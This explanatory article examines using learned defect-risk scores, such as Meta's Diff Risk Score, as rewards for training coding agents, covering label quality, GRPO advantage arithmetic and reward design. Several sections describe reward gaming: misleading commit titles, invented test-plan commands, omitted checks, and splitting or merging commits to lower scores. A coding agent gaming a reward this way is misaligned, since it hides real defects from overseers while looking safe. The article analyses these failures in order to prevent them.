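# Rewarding coding agents with a learned defect-risk score: how the score can be gamed and what limits the damage

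## What a defect-risk score is and why it might serve as a reward

A defect-risk score is the estimated probability that a change to a piece of software will introduce a defect. A statistical model computes it when a programmer submits the change, using features such as the change's length, the number of files it touches and the history of those files, or using the text of the change itself. Software engineers have studied such models since about 2000 under the name just-in-time defect prediction, and some large companies use them to decide which changes need extra review before release. The score is available within seconds, while defects can take months to appear, so it is a tempting reward for training AI systems that write code.

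Programmers keep a project's code in a version control system, which stores its history as a series of commits. A commit is a set of edits that a developer submits together, with a short message describing them and a record of who made them and when. Two similar terms are "diff", Meta's name for a proposed change, and "pull request", which on GitHub groups one or more commits for review.

### How a coding agent learns from rewards

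A coding agent is a language model that can use tools to read a project's files, run commands and edit code until it has a change to submit. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a reward function assigns each attempt a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make attempts with higher numbers more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it defines a probability distribution over what to write or do next.

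In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) used a simpler version of this scheme, in which the model writes its whole patch in one go, without tools. They collected bug reports from GitHub and the patches that developers had merged to fix them. At each training step, the model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. An attempt in the wrong format received a reward of −1. Any other attempt received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how closely its text matched the merged patch. The algorithm, GRPO, then computed a group-relative advantage for each attempt by subtracting the average reward of the 16 attempts at the same problem and scaling the result by the spread of those rewards. If all 16 attempts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

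Training on similarity to a human patch made the model better at fixing real issues, so a reward can be useful even when it is only a proxy for a working patch. Most designers still prefer to run the code. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, reviewed more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 and recommend test results as the primary reward for issue fixing wherever a project has tests. But tests only cover behaviour that somebody thought to test. A change can pass all of them and still cause an outage a month later, and a designer would like the reward to reflect such failures too.

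### Why real defects make a slow and sparse reward

The obvious approach is to wait and see which changes cause trouble, but that can take years. *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction* (Cabral, Minku and colleagues, 2019) found delays of up to 4,210 days (11.5 years) in ten GitHub projects. Typical delays are much shorter. *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) quotes the 2019 paper's finding that the medians were mostly near or below 90 days. Delays are longer in the Linux kernel, where an analysis of 125,183 bugs and their fixes on the site of the venture firm Pebblebed puts the average time to discovery at 2.1 years. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives a median of 0.7 years for the same data.

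Clean labels can also be wrong, because a change with no known defect may have an undiscovered one. Researchers therefore wait a fixed time before labeling a change clean. Cabral and colleagues consider 90 days a fair compromise between correct labels and fresh data. But where the median time to find a defect is about 90 days, this rule at first labels about half of the defective changes as clean.

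Serious defects are also rare. In the data that Meta used to train its risk model, 1,981 of 855,282 diffs caused a production incident, about one in 430. If an agent's changes caused incidents at that rate, a group of 16 attempts would contain at least one such change only about 4 percent of the time. In the other 96 percent, every attempt would get the same reward. Broader definitions of a defect reduce this problem. In ApacheJIT, a public data set of 106,674 commits from 14 Apache projects, about a quarter of the commits introduced a bug. But under any definition, at most one of the 16 attempts goes into the product. The others never run in production, so they never get a label.

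A risk score avoids these problems. It quickly gives every attempt a graded number, even those that nobody will ever merge. Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mockus (2025) report that their open-source risk scorer, *DRS-OSS*, responds in under one second for small commits and about five seconds for large ones.

### From change metrics to language models

Audris Mockus and David Weiss published the first well-known model of this kind in *Predicting Risk of Software Changes* (2000). The model predicted which modification requests for the 5ESS telephone switch's software would cause failures, using the number of subsystems and files touched, the number of lines added and the programmer's experience. Its predictions were coarse because one request could contain many separate changes.

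In 2013 Kamei, Shihab and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, brought the method down to the single change and tested it on more than 250,000 changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. They used 14 measures in five families, and most later work starts from their list:

- Size: lines added, lines deleted, and the length of the files before the change.
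- Diffusion: the number of subsystems, directories and files touched, and how evenly the edits spread over the files.
- History: how many developers had modified the files before, how long ago, and in how many separate changes.
- Experience: how many changes the author had made overall, recently, and in the same subsystems.
- Purpose: whether the change fixes an earlier defect.

The spread of edits is measured as the entropy H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, where pₖ is the share of modified lines in file k. A change that modifies 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files has an entropy of 1.46, out of a maximum of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58. The same 60 lines in one file have an entropy of zero. The purpose measure complicates training a bug-fixing agent, because in the open-source projects a change that fixed a defect was more likely than other changes to introduce a new one.

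Kamei and colleagues combined the measures by logistic regression, which weights each measure x by a fitted coefficient b and squeezes the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)))

With a cut-off at p = 0.5, their models caught 64 percent of the defect-inducing changes on average, and 34 percent of the changes they flagged were defect-inducing. For the open-source projects, the models flagged 3.4 changes a day, of which 1.3 were defect-inducing. This is useful for directing reviewers, who can tolerate some wasted effort, but it is less precise for judging which of an agent's attempts was better.

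They also ranked changes by p and calculated how many defect-inducing changes reviewers would find by inspecting only 20 percent of all modified lines. The reviewers would have found 5 percent in the open-source projects and 8 percent in the commercial ones, which is worse than picking at random, because large changes tend to come first in the ranking and use up the 20 percent. When they predicted risk per modified line instead, the figure rose to 35 percent on average. Anyone using such a score as a reward therefore has to choose between risk per change and risk per line.

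Later predictors take the code itself as input. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a case study at Amazon's Prime Video, describes the progression from neural networks that process the commit message and diff together to pre-trained code models such as CodeBERT, fine-tuned as classifiers. In the Prime Video system, a language model extracts structured measures from a diff, and a small classifier uses them to estimate risk. Sayedsalehi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the ApacheJIT commits, using the message, the diff and the older change metrics as input. Given one defective and one clean commit at random, their model ranks the defective one as riskier 89.5 percent of the time, compared with about 81 percent for earlier models on the same data. They caution that Llama's pre-training data may have included some of the Apache code.

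It is unclear how much of this progress comes from understanding code. *KG-Commit* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which a model that used only the amount of code changed matched far more complex ones. There is also evidence that predictors rely on surface cues in the text. If a predictor can perform nearly as well using line counts alone, an agent would probably learn to manipulate line counts first.

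### Where the labels come from

A predictor can only be as good as the record of which past changes caused defects. Few projects keep such a record, so researchers reconstruct it with an algorithm from 2005 called SZZ, after its inventors Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. SZZ first finds bug-fixing commits by searching commit messages for bug numbers or words like "fixed" and checking the matches against the project's bug tracker. It then looks up which earlier commit last touched the lines that each fix modified or deleted, and labels that commit as the cause of the bug.

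Both steps often go wrong. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with SZZ*, checked the first step in 38 Apache projects, partly by hand. Only about half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes were bug fixes, and SZZ missed about a fifth of the real ones. Many of these errors arose because people file feature requests and documentation problems as bugs. For the second step, Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, started from known fixes and compared the commits that SZZ blamed with those that developers had named as the cause. Across four data sets, only 41 to 49% of the commits that SZZ blamed were correct (its precision), and it found 58 to 68% of the commits that developers had named (its recall). A predictor trained on ordinary SZZ labels therefore learns from data that contain the errors of both steps.

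Some of the misses follow a pattern. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17.5 percent of bug fixes in a Linux data set only add lines, which leaves SZZ nothing to trace, and that in another 7.2 percent the bug came from a different file. Fixes that only add lines typically add a missing check. SZZ cannot use such a fix to identify the commit that omitted the check, so the training data understate the risk of leaving things out. An agent trained to lower its score would therefore lose little by omitting a check, and might even gain because the change would be shorter.

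The evidence suggests that bad labels do less harm than these error rates imply. Herbold and colleagues found that wrong labels in the training data made no significant difference to predictors, though wrong labels in the test data could distort the evaluation considerably. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) reports a study by Fan and colleagues in which the original SZZ did little harm to accuracy but one of its refinements, AG-SZZ, did significant harm. These results concern predictors that rank ordinary human commits, where errors can average out. They don't show that bad labels would be harmless with an agent that seeks out the changes on which the labels are wrong.

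Better labels are becoming available. Risse and Böhme had a language-model agent search for the commit that introduced a bug, using the fix and the history of the files the fix modified. On the Linux data, the agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, against 0.54 for SZZ. The agent can handle fixes that only add lines, but it still misses bugs that began in a file the fix does not change.

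### Meta's Diff Risk Score

Meta gets its labels from incident reviews instead of SZZ. Its engineers formally review every serious production incident, which Meta calls a SEV, and identify the diff that triggered it, if there was one. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) uses these labels for a Diff Risk Score, the probability that a diff will cause a SEV. The labels are cleaner than SZZ's, but SEVs are much rarer than bugs, and most ordinary bugs never cause one.

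The first production version was a logistic regression. Its designers computed nearly 100 candidate features and kept a small set, preferring those that were easy to explain and that engineers could act on.

| Family | Features in the logistic regression |
|---|---|
| Diff | Lines added and deleted relative to file size; whether the diff creates new files; whether it only creates new files |
| Diffusion | Number of files in the diff; number of authors who had modified those files |
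| Criticality | Earlier SEV in the same file; earlier SEV in the same folder; whether a file belongs to a high-criticality service |
| File | Total logical complexity of the files touched; programming language |
| Expertise | Whether the author created the file; number of diffs the author had landed before |

None of these features depends on what the new code does. Abreu and colleagues point out that a diff that only adds comments cannot cause a SEV, but the regression may flag it because an earlier SEV involved the same file. They therefore also trained language models that read the diff's title, its test plan (the commands its author ran to check the change) and the code changes. The best of these models, iDiffLlama-13B, is a version of Code Llama that Meta had further trained on its own code and past diffs. In a last round of fine-tuning, called risk alignment, the model learned to output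 1 after a diff that had caused a SEV and 0 after any other diff. The risk score is the probability the model gives to 1.

The training data were the 855,282 diffs mentioned above, which came from one organization within Meta between January 2022 and May 2023. The test set covered July to October 2023 and contained 181,052 diffs and 305 SEVs. The authors measured what share of the SEVs Meta would have caught by holding back the riskiest 5, 10 or 50 percent of diffs. Holding back diffs at random would catch 5, 10 or 50 percent of the SEVs on average.

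| Model | Riskiest 5% held back | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, a smaller language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iDiffLlama-13B without risk alignment | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iCodeLlama-34B, risk-aligned | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B, risk-aligned | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The best model also beat the regression in a second organization whose diffs it had not trained on. The 5 percent of diffs it scored as riskiest included 21.9 percent of the SEVs, compared with 11.9 percent for the regression.

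These are good results for a gate, but the score is far from reliable on any single diff. Holding back the 5 percent of the test set that the best model ranked riskiest would have stopped about 9,050 diffs and caught roughly 80 SEVs. More than 99 percent of the diffs held back did not cause a SEV. About 35 of the 305 SEVs came from the half of the diffs that the model ranked safest.

The scores are not literal probabilities either. SEVs are so rare, about one for every 430 harmless diffs, that Abreu and colleagues removed harmless diffs from the training data until there were five for every SEV. If a model fits that data perfectly, a score of 0.5 corresponds, by Bayes' rule, to a real probability of about 1 percent. This doesn't affect a gate, which needs only the ranking, but a reward that treats p as the chance of an incident would be badly wrong.

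Meta reported in August 2025 that it used the score, by then produced by a fine-tuned Llama model, in 19 ways, including choosing tests and reviewers. The best-known use is to relax code freezes, the periods around holidays and major events when engineers may not release changes. During one partner event in 2024, Meta let through more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with what it describes as minimal impact on production. Meta has also run a randomized trial of risk warnings.

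### No agent has yet trained on the score

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a coding agent with a defect-risk score as its reward. Masud and colleagues list the primary rewards for ten families of software tasks, and predicted defects are not among them. Such a score would fit their category of learned evaluators, which they distinguish from tests because these evaluators may drift as models change.

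The most closely related work uses risk information for purposes other than reward. *Improving Code Localization with Repository Memory* (2025) borrows the idea that bugs cluster in frequently modified files, and gives agents the commit history as an input to help them find the fault. Meta plans to have AI agents write changes that reduce risk, both in new diffs and in existing code. It has not said that it would train those agents on the risk score, but doing so would be a small step, since the agents' job would be to reduce risk and Meta already measures risk with a model.

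### Goodhart's law

Meta's gate already gives engineers a reason to lower the score. It blocks a diff that scores above the threshold and shows the author the reasons, along with actions that could lower the score. The engineer can then make the change safer or only make it look safer. Reinforcement learning gives a coding agent the same incentive over thousands of training steps, with no reviewer unless the designer adds one.

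The general worry goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separate four ways in which this happens. Each has a counterpart in commits:

- Regressional: picking the best score also picks the luckiest error. The lowest-risk commit out of 16 is partly the one whose risk the predictor most underestimates.
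- Extremal: hard optimization leads to cases where the old pattern no longer holds. Very short commits are safe when people write them now and then, but a feature delivered as 200 one-line commits resembles nothing in the training data.
- Causal: the measure goes along with the goal without producing it. Commits by experienced authors cause fewer defects, yet submitting the same code from a veteran's account prevents none.
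- Adversarial: somebody with other aims exploits the measure. A contractor who is paid for every commit that passes the gate titles a risky rewrite "fix typo".

A policy in training can end up behaving like the contractor without having any aims of its own. If misleading titles lower the risk score, attempts that happen to have them get more reward, and the training update makes such titles more common.

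## Turning the score into a reward

The simplest way to use a risk score in training is to add it to the test result:

R = T + λ(1 − p)

T is 1 if the attempt passes the task's tests and 0 if it fails, p is the risk score, and λ is a weight the designer chooses. The formula leaves open which piece of work gets the score, whether 1 − p is the right way to turn a risk into a reward, and whether the two parts should be added.

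### Which unit to score

A predictor is most reliable on the unit it was trained on, which is a commit for models trained on ApacheJIT and a diff for Meta's. If an agent submits one commit per task, the score needs no conversion. If it submits several, the designer needs a rule for combining their scores, and the agent can exploit that rule by choosing how to divide the work. Merging the commits into one diff avoids this, but the merged diff may be larger than almost anything in the predictor's training data.

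Masud and colleagues advise giving rewards at the finest level at which the feedback can be trusted. For defects, that level is probably the whole change, since many defects come from edits that cause a problem only in combination. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an attempt anyway, so the training signal doesn't identify which line raised the score.

### From a probability to a reward

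The usual candidates for the reward are 1 − p, the negative logarithm −ln p, the log-odds ln((1 − p)/p), and a threshold that gives 1 when p is below some cutoff and 0 when it is above. They differ in which improvements they reward most.

| Transform | Reward for lowering p from 0.5 to 0.4 | Reward for lowering p from 0.01 to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − p | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| −ln p | 0.22 | 2.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.41 | 2.31 |
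| Threshold at 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

If p is a real probability, a reward of 1 − p matches what the designer cares about. Lowering the risk from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents about eleven times as many defects as lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001, and it raises the reward by about eleven times as much. Both logarithmic versions raise the reward more for the second improvement, so they push the agent hardest on changes that were already safe. Their rewards also have no upper limit as p approaches zero.

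Meta's scores are inflated because its training data kept only five of every 430 or so harmless diffs. One advantage of log-odds is that this error adds the same constant, ln(430/5) ≈ 4.5, to every diff, and the constant drops out because GRPO only compares attempts at the same task. With 1 − p, the error would distort the differences between attempts. For example, four diffs with real risks between 0.010 and 0.020 would get raw scores between about 0.46 and 0.64, a spread 17 times too wide.

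A threshold reward works like Meta's gate. It gives the agent no reason to push p from 0.01 to 0.001, which limits what the agent can gain by gaming the score. But all attempts on the same side of the threshold get the same reward, and in most groups every attempt is on the same side, so the agent learns nothing from those groups.

### Combining the score with the tests

With a pass-or-fail T and λ below 1, any passing attempt gets a higher reward than any failing one. This is no longer true if T is the fraction of tests passed. In a project with 200 tests, breaking one lowers the reward by 0.005, and at λ = 0.1, lowering p by 0.05 raises it by the same amount.

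Groups in which every attempt fails are a problem even with a pass-or-fail T. The attempts then differ only in risk, and the least risky way to fail is probably to change almost nothing. The fix is to count the score only when the tests pass:

R = T × (1 + λ(1 − p))

Masud and colleagues recommend this kind of gate over weighted sums, which let a good proxy score make up for failed tests. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested such a gate on a different pair of rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. The model learned to be brief first, since that was easier. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often its answers went over the limit. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, accuracy on problems from the AIME competition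 rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent under GRPO, though far more answers went over the limit. The size of a code change is similar to the length of an answer, because an agent can control it much more easily than correctness.

The closest precedent for a coding agent is the reward in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025). It uses a learned score S, a language model's estimate of the probability that an attempt resolves the issue. The reward is 1 + S if the attempt passes the tests, S if it fails them, and S − 0.5 if the agent never finishes. An agent trained this way solved 54.8 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, compared with 51.8 percent for an agent trained with tests alone. So adding a learned score to tests can help. But S predicts a test result that is available immediately, which makes it much easier to train and check than a forecast of defects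 months away.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that simply blending a learned score with a correctness check often destabilizes training. Its method instead confines the score to two bands, from −α to α for wrong answers and from 1 − β to 1 + β for right ones. On maths problems whose answers are hard to check automatically, models trained this way scored 66.3, compared with 57.1 for the checker alone and 54.6 for the learned score alone. The method also stretches the scores in each group to fill the band, so it would treat risk scores ranging from 0.010 to 0.020 the same as scores ranging from 0.1 to 0.9.

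### Accuracy across commits and accuracy within a task

Published accuracy figures for risk predictors come from comparing commits across different tasks, authors and files, whereas reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task. A predictor can therefore have high published accuracy and still be useless for comparing those attempts.

Suppose half of all tasks involve fragile files, where 10 percent of changes cause a defect, and half involve stable files, where 1 percent do. A predictor whose only input is the type of file gives two attempts at the same task the same score, so it can't tell which is more likely to cause a defect. Across all tasks, it will still rank a random defective change above a random clean one about 72 percent of the time, with ties broken at random, which looks respectable.

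Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) state in *Poolwise* that adding any constant c(x) to all the scores for task x leaves every comparison within that task unchanged. This can help when the scores are biased. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), a test of demographic bias found that a reward model scored identical responses higher when the prompt specified a white or male person. The constant part of that bias has no effect on GRPO, but neither does a predictor's skill at telling risky tasks from safe ones.

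A score can correlate with quality overall but be much less reliable for comparing answers to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings overall, but only 0.27 within a prompt. Picking the answer with the highest score achieved 21 percent of the improvement over random choice that always picking the best answer would have achieved. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts.

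Nobody seems to have published the same breakdown for a risk predictor, but the inputs suggest that the gap could be at least as wide. Of the twelve kinds of feature in Meta's logistic regression, the number of diffs the author has landed is the same for every attempt. Seven more, including earlier SEVs and the complexity of the code, depend only on which files a diff touches, so they cancel whenever two attempts edit the same files. The other four measure the size and shape of the change. In log-odds the cancellation is exact, because the difference between attempts i and j is

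Σ bₖ(xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)

and any feature with the same value in both contributes zero. What remains is what the agent controls, mainly how much it writes and where. In the extreme case of LApredict, a logistic regression that *On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (2025) describes as focusing on added lines of code, the reward would simply favour whichever attempt adds the fewest lines.

Language-model predictors take the code itself as input, so they could in principle distinguish a careful attempt from a careless one. But Meta's models also use the title and test plan, which the agent would write.

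A predictor that picks good attempts within a task can still fail as a reward. Shum and colleagues compared two learned scorers that were almost equally good at choosing the best of several attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training went smoothly with the first but became unstable and collapsed with the second. The second scorer was worse at separating successful from failed attempts in general, and its scores were much further from real success rates. Choosing the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, while reinforcement learning uses the score of every attempt.

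### Why a small weight does not keep the influence small

A cautious designer might accept all this and set λ to 0.1, expecting the score to act as a gentle tie-breaker. Under GRPO, it doesn't stay gentle. As a formula, the group-relative advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R)

Take four attempts that all pass the tests, with λ = 0.1.

| Risk p | Reward R | Advantage | Advantage without dividing |
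|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 1.0990 | 1.07 | 0.0004 |
| 0.012 | 1.0988 | 0.53 | 0.0002 |
| 0.014 | 1.0986 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.020 | 1.0980 | −1.60 | −0.0006 |

The rewards differ by at most 0.001, yet the advantages are as large as those from a clear difference between passing and failing. Since T is the same for all four, the numerator is λ(mean(p) − pᵢ) and the denominator is λ·sd(p), so the weight λ cancels. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives the general rule that multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change its standardized value within the group. Changing the transform also makes little difference. With −ln p, the advantages are 1.19, 0.47, −0.13 and −1.53.

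Real implementations differ slightly. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), GRPO uses the unbiased standard deviation and adds 0.000001 to it to avoid dividing by zero. Using the unbiased standard deviation makes the advantages in this example 0.93, 0.46, 0 and −1.39. The added constant would reduce the score's influence as λ shrank, but it would halve the advantages only once λ fell to about 0.0002.

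If the two riskier attempts fail their tests, the advantages become almost exactly 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the risk score has practically no influence. So the score is negligible when test results differ within a group, but it alone determines the advantages when they agree. Groups in which every attempt passes become more common as the agent improves. If each attempt independently passes 90 percent of the time, all 16 attempts pass in 19 percent of groups. With a 99 percent pass rate, all 16 pass in 85 percent of groups.

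With tests alone, such groups provide no training signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimate that this would be true of 44 percent of groups of eight on a large set of maths problems, counting both all-pass and all-fail groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them. Adding a risk score makes rewards differ within every all-pass group, so a filter on the total reward would no longer remove these groups, and they train the model at full strength to lower p.

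The model may be learning mostly from noise, because the advantages are just as large when the four attempts are equally safe and their scores differ only through the predictor's small errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this case, in which a reward is a true value plus noise and the true values lie close together. Dropping the division raised the trained model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, from 48.7 to 52.6 percent. It made little difference on maths problems with exact pass-or-fail rewards.

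The variant Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so λ again controls how strongly the risk score affects training. In the last column of the table, the largest advantage is 0.0006 in size, compared with about 0.5 for an attempt in a group where half pass, so the risk score has almost no effect. The designer can raise λ to compensate, and the gate ensures that a large λ never makes a failing attempt better than a passing one. But λ then has to be chosen carefully. Liu and colleagues found that a small model trained without the division got the required output format right 0 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent under ordinary GRPO. The format reward ranged from 0 to 1 and the competing correctness reward from −3 to 3. *Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) also warns that the reward with the larger range dominates a plain sum.

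Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, standardizes each reward separately and then applies the weights. In the example, λ = 0.1 would give the four attempts 0.107, 0.053, 0 and −0.160. However, a last step rescales the whole batch of groups, which cancels λ again if every group in the batch passes all its tests.

### Prediction and intervention

A risk predictor estimates P(defect | x), how often past changes with certain features x turned out to be defective. A reward should instead reflect how likely a defect becomes when an agent gives its change those features on purpose, which causal inference writes as P(defect | do(x)). Where the two differ, rewarding the predictor's score leads to the causal variant of Goodhart's law.

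Engineers who list many commands in a test plan have usually run them and fixed whatever failed, so a detailed plan may well predict fewer incidents. An agent that writes the same plan without running anything would get the same lower risk score, though its code would be no better.

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) distinguish gaming, which changes a predictor's output but not the outcome, from improvement, which changes both. They prove that any method for designing classifiers that encourage improvement must solve a causal inference problem. So even high accuracy on past commits cannot show whether a defect-risk score will work as a reward. Showing that requires finding out how changing the features it uses affects defects.

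A non-causal feature can still be worth keeping in the score. Miller and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only a non-causal feature and still encourages improvement, because changing the feature and its underlying cause together is easier than changing the feature alone. The same could be true for a coding agent if running the tests were the easiest way to write a convincing plan, but making up commands is easier for a language model. A designer could compare the plan with the log of commands the agent ran and reject any attempt whose plan lists a command that isn't in the log. Running the commands would then be the easiest way to get credit, though the agent could still pick commands that test very little.

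### The case for using the score

Some features, such as the size of a change, are at least partly causal. Every added line is another place to make a mistake, and reviewers can check a short change more thoroughly. If an agent habitually rewrites code unnecessarily, rewarding smaller changes would probably reduce real defects, even if the predictor has learned only a correlation between size and defects.

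A score also distinguishes between attempts that all pass the tests. In *GDPO*, Liu and colleagues added a reward for programs that run without compilation or runtime errors. Under GRPO, the share of programs with such errors on the CodeContests problems fell from 14.1 to 3.9 percent, and the pass rate rose slightly. So rewarding fewer faults alongside passing tests can work. However, that reward came from running the programs, so an agent could not increase it by rewording a title.

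Whether a predicted defect rate can do the same depends on the kind of errors it makes. Random errors partly average out over thousands of groups. Systematic errors, such as lower scores for short changes regardless of what they leave out, push the agent in the same direction every time. A weak but unbiased predictor might therefore make the agent somewhat more careful, while a biased one could do harm even if it is more accurate across commits.

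### A check before training

A designer can test for this before training begins. The agent attempts a few hundred tasks, perhaps 16 times each. The designer keeps the attempts that pass the training tests and looks for defects in them with extra tests and human review. The predictor then ranks the attempts at each task by risk. The attempts should come from the agent and the tasks from its training set because, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains, accuracy on other material can be misleading.

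The main measure is how often the defective attempt has the higher risk score when it is paired with a clean attempt at the same task. Ties count as half, so chance is 50 percent. The share of the possible improvement over random choice that the score achieves, which Landesberg calculates, is also useful. If a quarter of the passing attempts are defective and every task has at least one clean attempt, choosing at random gives a defective attempt 25 percent of the time, and choosing perfectly never does. A predictor whose lowest-risk pick is defective 20 percent of the time achieves a fifth of the possible improvement.

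The designer should then repeat the ranking using only the number of changed lines. If this ranking is as good as the risk score's, the score is in effect a length penalty, and an explicit one would be easier to compute and understand. Comparing attempts of similar size shows whether the predictor picks up anything besides size.

Extra tests won't reveal the slow defects that motivated the score. For those, a team can use changes that it withdrew after an incident and later resubmitted. The two versions form a pair with a known outcome, although people wrote them rather than agents. The second version is often longer because it adds a missing check, and a predictor that relies on size will then rate the safer version as riskier.

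## Splitting one change into several commits

If a predictor relies heavily on the size of a change, an agent can get lower risk scores by splitting the same code into smaller commits. Whether this raises the reward depends on how the designer combines the commits' scores.

### A worked example

Take a predictor that uses only the number of modified lines:

p = 0.02 × (lines / 400)^0.5

An agent completes a task by changing 400 lines. A single commit containing all of them scores 0.02, while each of four 100-line commits scores 0.02 × 0.25^0.5 = 0.01. The final code is identical either way, so it contains the same defects. The reward for the task must be a single number, and there are four obvious ways to compute it.

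| Rule | One commit | Four commits | Effect of n equal commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 | × n^(−g) |
| Maximum | 0.02 | 0.01 | × n^(−g) |
| Sum | 0.02 | 0.04 | × n^(1−g) |
| Chance of at least one defect | 0.02 | 0.039 | about × n^(1−g) while risks are small |

The last column covers any predictor of the form p = a × s^g, where s is the number of lines and g is 0.5 in this example. Each of n equal parts scores a × (s/n)^g, which is the original score times n^(−g). The mean and maximum of the parts' scores equal that value, and the sum is n times as large.

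The mean and the maximum therefore reward splitting whenever g is above zero. With the sum, the direction depends on g:

| Exponent g | Mean or maximum after a four-way split | Sum after a four-way split |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | × 0.71 | × 2.83 |
| 0.5 | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| 1 | × 0.25 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 0.125 | × 0.5 |

When g is below 1, the sum rewards merging commits. Two unrelated 200-line fixes score 0.014 each, or 0.028 in total, but only 0.02 as a single commit. An agent trained on the sum would learn to put everything into one commit, including clean-ups that a reviewer would rather see separately.

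If 0.02 is the right risk for the whole change, then after the split the mean of the four scores is half the right value and their sum is double it. The predictor may still be accurate on past commits, because most 100-line commits in its training data were complete changes, each with its own chance of a misunderstanding, whereas these four are parts of a single change. The formula for the chance of at least one defect, 1 − (1 − 0.01)^4, also assumes that the four commits fail independently, which is doubtful when they edit the same code. Without that assumption, the scores only imply that the chance is between 0.01, the highest score, and 0.04, their sum.

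For a predictor that uses only size, an exact correction is to raise each score to the power 1/g, add the results, and raise the total to the power g. In the example this gives √(4 × 0.01²) = 0.02. The correction also works for unequal pieces, but it stops working once other features affect the score.

Suppose four attempts produce the same passing code, three with a single commit each and one with four commits. If the penalty uses the mean of the commits' risk scores, GRPO gives the split attempt an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, however small λ is. Summing the scores instead reverses the signs.

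### How real predictors respond

Nobody seems to have measured how much an agent would split its work to lower a risk score, but existing predictors have features that would reward it. In Meta's production regression, Abreu and colleagues use the logarithm of the share of lines modified and the logarithm of the number of files. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, take logarithms of all the continuous features in a related Meta model. A logistic regression on the logarithm of size has the form

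p / (1 − p) = e^b₀ × s^g

When p is small, the left side is almost equal to p, so the model is close to the formula in the example, with the fitted coefficient as the exponent. Mockus and colleagues found that risk rises with the number of modified lines and the number of files. They report the direction and significance of each effect but not the coefficients, so the exponent for Meta's code is unknown.

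The results of Kamei and colleagues suggest an exponent below 1, meaning that risk grew more slowly than size. If risk were proportional to size, the top-ranked 20 percent of modified lines would have contained about 20 percent of the defect-inducing changes, not the 5 to 8 percent they found. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 1. With such a predictor, using the mean or maximum would reward splitting, while using the sum would reward merging.

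The resulting commits need not be unusually small. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018) cites a median of 20 modified lines per pull request. Splitting the 400-line change evenly into 20 commits gives each one 20 lines and a score of 0.0045.

Splitting also affects yes-or-no features. Both Meta models use earlier SEVs in the touched files as a feature, and in the model of Mockus and colleagues it is the strongest predictor of risk. If an agent puts the one file with an earlier SEV into its own commit, the rest of the work no longer carries that penalty. Both models also have a feature for diffs that only create new files. Mockus and colleagues expected such diffs to be safer because other code is unlikely to use the new files immediately, and their data weakly support this. An agent could write all the new functionality in new files, submit them first, and activate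 it with a one-line commit. Both commits would look safe, the first because it only creates files and the second because it is short, even though any failure would begin with the second.

Scoring a change by its maximum limits some of these tricks, since the riskiest commit still determines the score. The mean is easier to exploit. One commit of 397 lines and three of one line each have a mean score of 0.0057, lower than the 0.01 for four equal commits, although almost all the work is in one commit. An agent could get a similar effect by adding commits that change only blank lines.

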